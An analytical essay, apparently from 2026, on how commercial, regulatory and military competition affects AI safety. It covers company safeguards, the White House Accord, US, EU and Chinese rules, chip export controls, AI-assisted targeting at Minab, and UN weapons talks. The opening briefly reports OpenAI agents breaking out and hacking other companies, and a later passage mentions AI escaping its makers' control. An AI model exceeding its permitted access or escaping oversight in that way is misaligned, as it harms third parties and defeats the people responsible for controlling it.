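The disclosure in July 2026 that OpenAI's agents had hacked other companies led to more safety work. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, OpenAI described stronger monitoring and better security for its research systems. It cited the agents' break-out and early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach its safety policy's "Critical" level for hacking. The new monitoring adds about 20 percent to computing costs, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

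On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that such a model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document a model's safety before continuing certain kinds of frontier training.

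But there is also evidence that OpenAI had neglected safety before the break-out. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that executives had brushed aside internal warnings months earlier. The executives may have wanted to keep up with rivals, but overconfidence or poor management could also explain this. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

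### The resignations of Coxon and Robinson

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to *AISN #81* (2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science research, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, but he considered current models low-risk. Hubinger therefore shared much of Coxon's fear about the future, though his estimate is not evidence about whether the companies are acting responsibly.

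David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October. He called the company's culture "broken" (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

Robinson's job gave him a good view of how OpenAI handled safety, and both men left well-paid jobs, which makes their concern more credible. The controls OpenAI introduced in August give its reply some support. But both men criticised their companies' general conduct, and a broken culture can have many causes besides competition.

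### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence together with the heads of six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control and audit:

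1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

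The accord creates no legal requirements or penalties and does not limit how fast a company may advance. Trump called it "morally binding" and wanted the companies to police themselves. He was also considering a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Amodei called the accord only "a start".

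If all six companies paid for similar controls, none would lose ground to the others. But the accord does not specify how good the controls must be, so a company could save time by using weak ones. The auditors also report to each company's own directors, which gives its rivals little assurance. In Gan's model, even thorough audits would not slow the race, though they would make it less dangerous.

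### Delays, joint tests and the "race to the top"

Companies have also held models back. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed new frontier models by six weeks because the programs that detect misuse were not good enough. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the company had also limited its employees' use of a frontier model while it strengthened monitoring, and had given outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic also planned to try waiting two weeks before using a frontier model to train other models.

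OpenAI similarly said that it put itself at a competitive disadvantage when it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models to improve safety and security, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Altman also said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". But the company was still seeking money it could use to compete, reportedly at least $30 billion from private investors.

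These decisions show that companies sometimes act cautiously despite competition. How much they gave up is harder to judge, because they chose what to disclose and had reason to look responsible. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September, 73 percent of Americans worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm. A company may be able to reassure such people with a short delay while losing little, especially if it already has a strong product on sale.

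Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that competition can improve safety through a "Race to the Top". Anthropic has asked recruits who chose it because of a particular safety practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice afterward. Customers and journalists can exert similar pressure.

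Amodei is describing his own company's success, and he does not claim that this pressure has replaced the race to the bottom, which he calls "very real". But some outside evidence supports his theory. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September, and later that month five other companies endorsed outside evaluation in the White House Accord. The hacking incidents probably helped to persuade them too.

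In 2025 the rivals OpenAI and Anthropic also ran safety tests on each other's already released models. Such tests can reveal faults that a company's own staff have missed, but they cannot prevent a hasty release if they take place after it. Felstead lists deeper forms of cooperation, such as sharing computing power for safety work or agreeing to pause if a model crosses a dangerous threshold. Companies may avoid these for fear of breaking antitrust law, and in 2024 Anthropic asked American regulators to clarify what cooperation the law permits.

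Spending on safety has risen in at least some areas, such as monitoring at OpenAI. But safety can still fall behind if a company increases its spending on capability faster. Comparing companies would require consistently measured figures for the share of staff and computing power that each devotes to safety.

### What 272 experts expect

Expert opinion supports concern about competition, but it is not evidence of what companies have done. In late 2025, 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* rated 24 risks over the next five years. "Competitive dynamics", a race between developers or states that increases the risk of unsafe releases, tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5.

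The experts estimated a 16.6 percent chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics if organisations took no additional precautions. With practical precautions, their estimate fell to between 5 and 10 percent, but their estimate for dangerous capabilities stayed above 10 percent. The panel apparently thought a race would be easier to make safe than dangerous capabilities.

These percentages are averages of personal judgements. The experts could count an event as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or if it cost more than $100 billion, and a single severe hurricane can cost that much. The panel was also not independent of the research on AI races. Many of the study's authors served as experts, and its authors include Han and ÓhÉigeartaigh, who have both written about such races.

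### American rivals and China

Rivalry between American companies explains more of the documented changes in testing than rivalry with China does. OpenAI hurried GPT-4o out to get ahead of Google. Altman's response to DeepSeek shows that a Chinese company can also speed up American releases, but there is no comparable account of a Chinese release shortening a particular safety test. Anthropic does not distinguish between American and Chinese companies in its promises about competitors.

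China matters more in arguments against a long pause than against longer tests. Amodei blames commercial competition for the race to the bottom, but he opposes stopping altogether because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A company can lengthen its tests without accepting that risk, because the delay can be shorter than its lead. Anthropic's six-week delay was less than half the 93 days by which the best Chinese open-weight model trailed in early December. During the delay, Anthropic was more likely to lose customers to OpenAI or Google than to Moonshot.

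A rule that bound only American companies could therefore relieve much of the pressure to shorten tests and publish reports late. It would do less to make a long pause acceptable, because Chinese developers could use the time to catch up. The White House Accord covers no Chinese company, and The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump dismissed appeals for cooperation with China in the same week he signed the accord.

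## How governments relax their own rules to keep up

Governments decide how much care companies must legally take, and a government that fears falling behind may require less. Economists call this regulatory competition, in which governments set their rules partly to attract or keep business that could go elsewhere.

### How competition can undo a rule

Suppose a country is considering a rule that requires outside tests of every powerful model made there. The tests would cost its AI company 4 and spare the country harm worth 10, a net gain of 6. But if the company moved to a country without the rule, the first country would lose taxes and jobs worth 8. It would still suffer most of the harm, say 7 of the 10, because its people could keep using the company's chatbot. The rule would then prevent harm worth only 3 at a cost of 8.

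A government that expects an AI company to leave over a testing rule will weaken the rule or never adopt it. This happens even if the company never moves, as long as the government believes it would. If the country it might move to had the same rule, the company would gain nothing by moving, and both countries could keep their tests.

A government that wants to lead in AI may also drop a rule because the rule would delay the next model by a few months, even if no company would move abroad. But governments relax rules for other reasons too, and a common rule would remove only the competitive reason.

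| Reason for relaxing a rule | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Competition with other countries | The change follows a rival's progress or a rival's weaker rule, and it affects work in which speed matters |
| Lobbying | Companies asked for the change, and it helps them even where they have no foreign rival |
| Ideology | Politicians promised the change before the rival's move, or made similar changes where there was no race |
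| Correcting a bad rule | The rule could not work as written, and its replacement protects people about as well |

### The United States

President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government and told agencies to guard against discrimination by AI. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a new order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes the change as a shift from managing risks to removing barriers.

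The timing suggests that Trump revoked Biden's order more out of ideology than fear of China. DeepSeek released R1, the model that alarmed American companies, on the day of the revocation, too late to have caused it. The Republican platform had promised the revocation in July 2024, and Government Technology reported that people expected it before Trump took office. Trump also revoked dozens of Biden's other policies that day, including those on immigration and climate. Revoking the order weakened safety protections because the government lost a legal means of learning about dangerous models, though some experts had thought the order too weak.

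Competition was more prominent in the AI Action Plan of July 2025. The White House told agencies to look for rules that hindered AI and to consider giving less AI money to states with burdensome laws. It also wanted to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's voluntary guidelines on AI risk. Removing those references would not speed up research, so the race can't explain that part. Other parts of the plan would increase safety, including government tests of frontier models for national security risks, research into controlling AI, and checks on customers who order synthetic DNA.

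Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI by putting a ten-year ban on state AI rules in a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it. Republican lawmakers tried again in November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register). He wrote that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that cumbersome regulation would stop American companies from winning. He also objected that 50 sets of rules were hard on start-ups, that some states regulated beyond their borders, and that a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination" could force models to give false answers. The order created a task force to sue states and made those with "onerous"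 AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws, except in areas such as child safety and the states' own use of AI.

The complaint about 50 sets of rules would be just as strong if China had no AI industry, and the objection to Colorado's law is largely ideological. The order therefore gives some support to the competitive explanation but does not separate competition from these other motives. The people with the most to lose are those whom such state laws protect, such as job applicants whom a hiring program rejects because of their age or race.

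A president alone cannot cancel a state law. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt to override state AI laws since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026). Congress could override these laws, but the 2026 drafts would have replaced them with federal duties. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal to suspend states' power over AI for three years. The same draft would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about advanced AI.

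Senate negotiators wanted to go further, with a draft bill that would have given companies a legal duty of care and let Washington block unsafe models (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A federal law of that kind could be stricter than the state laws it overrode. But Chen reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress would not take the lead on regulating AI safety. The White House Accord that companies signed later that month made only a "vague reference" to future laws, in Basu's words.

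### Faster permits for data centres

Relaxing rules helps a country in an AI race most directly when it speeds up data centre construction, because a company cannot train its next model without enough electricity and computers. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to exempt large data centres from detailed environmental reviews where the law allowed it, to offer federal land for them, and to speed up permits under the clean air and clean water laws. Early that December the Environmental Protection Agency set up a group to advise companies on permits, according to Dentons' *Executive Order Establishes National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*.

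Biden had wanted fast construction too. In January 2025 he signed an order on the infrastructure America needed for "economic competitiveness" in AI, according to the legal notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* record. It required developers who built on federal land to supply enough clean power for their data centres. Trump revoked it when he issued his own order. Both presidents faced the same competition from China, so competition can explain why both hurried, but ideology better explains why only Trump dropped the clean-power requirement. Dropping it mainly harms the environment and people who live near the new power plants.

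### The European Union

In July 2026 the European Union made its first major changes to the AI Act. Its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postpones duties for high-risk systems in sensitive areas from August 2026 to December 2027. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit and law enforcement among these areas. Duties for high-risk AI inside products such as medical devices will start in August 2028, a year later than planned.

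The EU says it delayed the rules because the detailed technical standards that companies would follow to show compliance were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. Companies had worried about the August 2026 date for this reason, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*. An employer has a legitimate complaint if it must prove that a hiring program is fair without an agreed way to measure fairness.

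The European Commission presented its proposal as part of a programme to strengthen the EU's competitiveness and reduce regulatory burdens. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, had asked for a two-year pause.

The final delay is longer than the missing standards require. The Commission had proposed starting the duties earlier if the standards were ready, but lawmakers chose fixed dates. Even if the standards arrive in early 2027, job applicants and borrowers will wait until December for the Act's protections, such as human oversight and better data, though older laws against discrimination still cover them. Fixed dates do let companies know exactly when they must comply, and they remove any incentive to delay the standards.

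Some of the other changes weaken protection and some strengthen it. Employers must now support their staff's training in AI but need not guarantee a particular level of knowledge. Companies may process sensitive personal data, such as information about health or ethnicity, to correct bias in a wider range of AI systems. This gives up some privacy to reduce discrimination. The EU also banned AI systems that make realistic nude images of identifiable people without their consent, and it strengthened the Commission's AI Office, which can inspect and fine companies. A separate proposal to amend European privacy law was still before the legislature in July, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

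The EU did not postpone the duties on makers of the largest general-purpose models. If lawmakers had mainly wanted to help European developers catch up with the frontier, those duties would have been an obvious first choice to postpone. The delay was therefore mostly a way to correct an unworkable timetable, though lobbying and worries about competitiveness probably made it longer.

### China

China has promoted AI while regulating it. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, make companies responsible for what their public chatbots produce. The output must respect "core socialist values", and services that could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the government.

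The regulator's first draft, in April 2023, was stricter. It would have required companies to guarantee that their training data and their chatbots' answers were accurate. The final version requires only effective steps to improve accuracy, and it exempts AI that companies do not offer to the public. Chinese developers were then trying to catch up with ChatGPT, so competition may have influenced the changes. But no developer could have guaranteed accuracy, which explains the weaker accuracy rule at least as well. The exemption matters more for frontier safety, because AI could escape its makers' control before they release it.

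In September 2025, months after DeepSeek's success, China began to require labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. AI services must add visible notices and hidden marks, and online platforms must check for the marks. At the same time, the government was promoting AI adoption across the whole economy through its AI Plus plan. Chen's article in Global Times describes regulation and development as advancing in parallel. Global Times is a state newspaper and has reason to flatter the government, but the dates support this description.

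The labelling rules show that China did not simply lower its standards while its companies were catching up. But its strictest rules on chatbots concern deception and political content, so they protect the Communist Party from criticism as well as the public from fakes. They do little to protect people's privacy from the state. Neither the 2023 measures nor the labelling rules require a developer to test whether an unreleased model could help make a weapon or escape control.

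### Export controls: slowing the rival

A country that can slow its rival has less need to relax its own rules. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In theory, a larger lead could give American developers time for more safety work, but the government also has to want that work done. Biden combined chip controls with reporting requirements for American developers, while Trump dropped the requirements and later eased the controls.

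After a summit with Xi in 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip for training and running AI. In January 2026 the US government began to consider licences case by case. This followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. The government could also collect a 25 percent tariff on the sales (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

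Lobbying and revenue explain the U.S. decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China better than a race does, since a country intent on slowing its rival would not sell it better chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, replied that giving up the Chinese market would harm the American technology industry. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, which relied on three unnamed people, reported that the head of the export-control agency pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

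Beijing then held up the chips itself. Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but Chinese customs was still blocking the chips in September, Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. However, James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, described limited deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Still, a government focused only on racing would have wanted every chip it could get. Beijing may have put the growth of its own chip industry ahead of short-term speed, or held back purchases as a bargaining tactic.

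In November 2026 Nvidia stopped these shipments without explaining why. Washington also closed a gap that had let Chinese companies rent chips they could not buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced restrictions on remote access through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule, in force since 19 November, requires exporters to have a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China. Exporters also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

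The US government has suspended a rule that would extend its export restrictions to the affiliates of blacklisted companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension until 10 January 2027.

American export controls on chips have probably slowed China by limiting its computing power, but they have also given Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, reports that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI server chips fell from roughly 95 percent in 2022 to 55 percent in 2025, when Chinese makers had 41 percent. Beijing's own efforts to replace foreign chips explain some of the drop. Mills also describes a $2 billion smuggling allegation and a licensed buyer whose Beijing office appeared vacant. The length of the delay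 is uncertain because nobody can observe how fast Chinese AI would have advanced with free access to American chips, but it should shrink as Chinese chips improve.

### When strict rules spread

Strict rules can also spread from one country to another, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford called the "Brussels effect" in 2012. A company that wants to sell in a large, strict market may follow that market's rules everywhere because one version of a product is cheaper to make than two. The AI Act can work this way because, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, it covers companies anywhere in the world that put AI on the EU market.

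In the earlier example, the company could escape the tests by moving because they applied only to models made in the country. If they applied to every model sold there, the company could escape them only by giving up its customers there. A government with a large market can therefore regulate products with less fear of losing companies. A large market helps much less in regulating data-centre pollution or research on models used only inside the company, because those rules have to apply where the work takes place.

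The Brussels effect should also be stronger for testing a model for dangerous abilities than for labeling, which a developer can limit to European users. If a developer tests a model so that it can sell it in Europe, the tests also cover the same model in Texas. Or a developer can withhold a model from Europe, as Meta did with a new one in 2024 because of the EU's unpredictable rules. Delays to the AI Act weaken the effect too, because a duty that does not yet apply in Europe gives companies little reason to comply elsewhere.

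### American states and voters

California passed a law in September 2025 that requires large AI developers to publish safety policies and report serious incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law that December, days after Trump's order against state laws. By June 2026, states were increasingly regulating AI despite Trump's warning, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are* (2026).

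No state has more to lose than California if AI developers leave, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters there. California still passed a law regulating them, but a year earlier Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill that would have required precautions against catastrophe and let the state sue developers that caused one. Competition or lobbying may therefore have made the law less strict without preventing it.

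Local voters have resisted data centres more firmly. Opponents complain of higher utility bills, water use and air pollution.

A town bears most of these costs, while much of the benefit goes to companies and customers elsewhere, so its voters have little reason to accept a data centre to help beat China. Their resistance can slow AI development, but a company that one town turns away may build in another, and many states use tax breaks to compete for data centres.

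A few members of Congress want far stricter limits. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw superintelligence and AI with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks Democratic control could lead to a federal standard but does not expect it to end the patchwork of state laws.

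### Is there a general race to the bottom?

The record does not show governments steadily relaxing their rules in response to one another. Trump revoked Biden's order mainly for domestic reasons, China introduced labelling requirements later the same year, and the EU added new bans while it postponed older requirements.

In February 2025 the European Commission announced plans to withdraw a proposed law on liability for damage caused by AI. The decision looks like a response to Washington, because Vance warned the Paris summit against excessive regulation on the same day. But the Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement on the law, and European governments had been divided over it before Trump returned to office.

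Competition may better explain why governments have never adopted some rules. The United States, the European Union and China do not limit how fast a company may make its AI more capable. A country that set such a limit could fall behind in the race, while other countries would share the benefit of the lower risk. Governments have been much readier to adopt labeling requirements and bans on fake nude images, which barely slow developers.

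Regulatory competition would produce this difference, but so would doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe. A government that resists a speed limit only because of competition should accept one once its main rival verifiably has, while a government that doubts the danger would still refuse. No government has yet had to decide whether to follow its main rival in accepting such a limit.

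## Military AI under competition

In war, speed is often an advantage in itself. An army that finds and hits its enemy's guns first may never face return fire, whereas a company that releases a chatbot a week late can still sell it. Military AI is also more secret than commercial AI. Anyone can test a released chatbot, but armies don't let rivals examine their targeting software, and a software update can remove a drone's need for a person's approval before it attacks. A failure in a military AI system can also start or widen a war if the other side mistakes it for a deliberate attack.

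### From faster targeting to less review

Suppose two armies hunt each other's rocket launchers. Each needs 30 minutes to find a launcher, check that it is a real target and hit it, but a launcher's crew can fire and drive away in 25. If one army buys software that cuts its time to 20 minutes, it will destroy launchers that used to escape. The other army may need years to buy similar software, and it cannot make its missiles fly faster, so its quickest way to save time is to shorten the check. If the first army then shortens its check too, both will hit more wrong targets.

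Software can also shorten reviews by suggesting more targets. If 50 officers each work eight hours a day and together check 100 targets, they can spend four hours on each target. With 1,000 targets, they have 24 minutes for each. Suppose 1 percent of the suggested targets are wrong, and a four-hour check catches 90 percent of these errors but a 24-minute check catches only half. Mistaken strikes then rise from one every ten days to five a day, a fiftyfold increase from ten times as many targets.

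These numbers are invented. Better software could also improve the checks, for instance by comparing old and new satellite photographs. The result depends on whether commanders use the time saved for checking or for more strikes.

A mistake by an automated weapon could lead to escalation between nuclear powers. An American drone that returns fire automatically might mistake a Chinese ship's radar for an attack and shoot. If Chinese defences also respond automatically, officers on both sides may learn of the battle only after it has begun. The new incident channel between Washington and Beijing would help only if someone had time to use it. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly within minutes that it was a false alarm, which would have been too late if the response had been automatic.

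### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States used AI to choose targets on a large scale in the war on Iran that it and Israel began on 28 February 2026. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes the main system, Maven, made by the American company Palantir. Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It then identified the unit best placed to strike each target and proposed routes and munitions.

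Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that Maven condenses hours or days of planning into minutes. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Claude model, which ran inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. American forces had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

On the first morning of the war, American missiles struck an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab, near a military base. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Most reports say about 120 of the dead were children.

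The Pentagon has not published its findings, so the reported causes come mainly from unnamed officials. American forces used outdated coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the people preparing the strike missed the note. It also reports that the military's computer systems did not share data properly.

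Three people told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence before the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. The warnings were part of the software for preparing targets, and officials bypassed them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Erfan (2026) reports in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* that Bloomberg's sources also blamed staffing cuts and overreliance on AI.

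Accounts differ on how far AI was at fault. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, while Semafor's sources blamed people. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Amodei said in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and that a human makes the final decision. David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes a person made the final decision at Minab.

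These accounts do not necessarily conflict. If the database still listed the school as part of the base, Maven could have recommended it as a target without malfunctioning, and a person could have approved it without noticing anything wrong. Semafor reports that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but a reviewer would have needed to compare them with older images to see the change. Human approval is unlikely to catch this kind of error when the reviewer relies on the same outdated record as the system.

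The ignored warnings are the most direct reported link between haste and the deaths, but they do not show that an AI race caused the haste. Iran had no comparable targeting system to keep up with, and commanders who open a war with a surprise attack want to hit many targets quickly regardless of what China is doing.

Rivalry may have mattered earlier, since the Pentagon said it created Project Maven in 2017 "to maintain advantages over increasingly capable adversaries and competitors". To connect that aim with Minab, an investigator would have to show that fear of a rival led the Pentagon to introduce Maven with weaker checks or to cut the staff who protected civilians, but no published evidence shows either.

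The Pentagon opened an independent investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Newsweek reported that the findings were still unpublished on 26 November. The public therefore does not know how long the reviewers had, what Maven showed them or who decided to ignore the warnings.

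Central Command, which ran the American campaign, has since tightened its targeting procedures. It also uses AI more widely to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). AI could make strikes safer by catching outdated records that people miss, but not if commanders rely on it instead of doing their own checks.

### What American and Chinese policies allow

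Neither the United States nor China has renounced autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not that a person approve every attack. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy defence secretary can waive this review if the military need is urgent.

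China said in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, it described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout their operation, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to learn beyond what their makers expected. Few armies would want a weapon with all these features. A drone that chose its own targets but obeyed a recall order would not fit the description.

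The United States and China have gone further on nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use them. The vaguer pledge on military decisions that Bessent described in November 2026 could also cover conventional weapons.

Fear of China has changed what the Pentagon buys. In August 2023 it announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of inexpensive autonomous drones and other systems within two years. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defence secretary, said it would help overcome China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and people. The programme fell short of its target. The Wall Street Journal reported that some of the systems were unreliable, and others were too expensive or too slow to make.

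Evidence about testing is weaker. In an AI strategy issued in January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the armed forces to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wanted them to be able to use new commercial models within 30 days of public release. The strategy clearly favors speed over caution for the sake of military advantage, but it does not establish that the Pentagon shortened any particular test.

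Other cuts to safety work had different stated reasons. In May 2025 Hegseth roughly halved the staff of the office that oversees the testing of new weapons, saying this would remove duplication and save money. Much less is publicly known about Chinese testing, so the two countries are hard to compare.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and the armed forces began using Claude on classified networks. Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that attack without human involvement. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes" and gave the company until 27 February 2026 to agree.

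Amodei refused, arguing that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that they might one day be important for national defence. The Pentagon replied that it had no plans for either use, but that a supplier should not set limits on lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the official in charge of its technology, told CBS that the United States also had to prepare for what China was doing.

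When the deadline passed, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to replace them. Hegseth declared the company a "supply-chain risk", a label meant for suppliers through which an enemy might sabotage or spy. The war on Iran began the next day, with Claude still part of Maven.

Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California suspended the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company unlawfully for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case. By late September relations had improved enough for Anthropic to sign the White House Accord with Trump.

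The dispute shows how hard it is for one supplier to restrain a military that can buy from others. Within hours of the deadline, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. It said the agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and the use of its AI to direct autonomous weapons. But the published wording on weapons applied only where law or Pentagon policy already required human control, and the Pentagon can change its own policy. The government later disclosed in a court brief that the military was using xAI's Grok in Project Maven for operations against Iran, according to Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk’s Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes*.

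A common rule for all American suppliers would have removed the commercial penalty for refusing. It would not have settled the argument about China, because Chinese suppliers could still have accepted such work. It also would not have resolved the Pentagon's objection that elected governments, not companies, should decide how to defend a country. That objection would be just as strong if the United States had no rival.

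### Ten years of talks at the UN

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Government experts had an earlier mandate, recorded by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025), that only let them draft "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether it would be binding.

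At the review conference in Geneva in November 2026, a clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing laws of war were enough, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

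The proposal grew weaker as the week went on. Løvold (2026), who sympathises with the treaty's supporters, describes the final night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. At about two in the morning, delegates were considering a text to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions", though the instrument no longer had to be a treaty. Russia reportedly objected to those words too. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions had been removed.

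The experts now have until the end of 2028 to write the instrument. States will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding, and Russia or the United States can then block it again. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". The result does not prohibit any weapons, but it is progress because the experts may now draft a complete text.

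The result fits the theory that states avoid limits on weapons that might give them an advantage, but does not prove it, because Russia was already using large numbers of drones in its war in Ukraine and the Trump administration opposes most international rules on AI. A group of willing states could still write a treaty outside the convention, though probably without Russia or the United States.

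### The REAIM declarations

Governments have also discussed military AI at the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits. The resulting texts are voluntary and cover all military uses of AI, including logistics and intelligence.

| Summit | Text | Support | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 countries | Endorsed | Endorsed |
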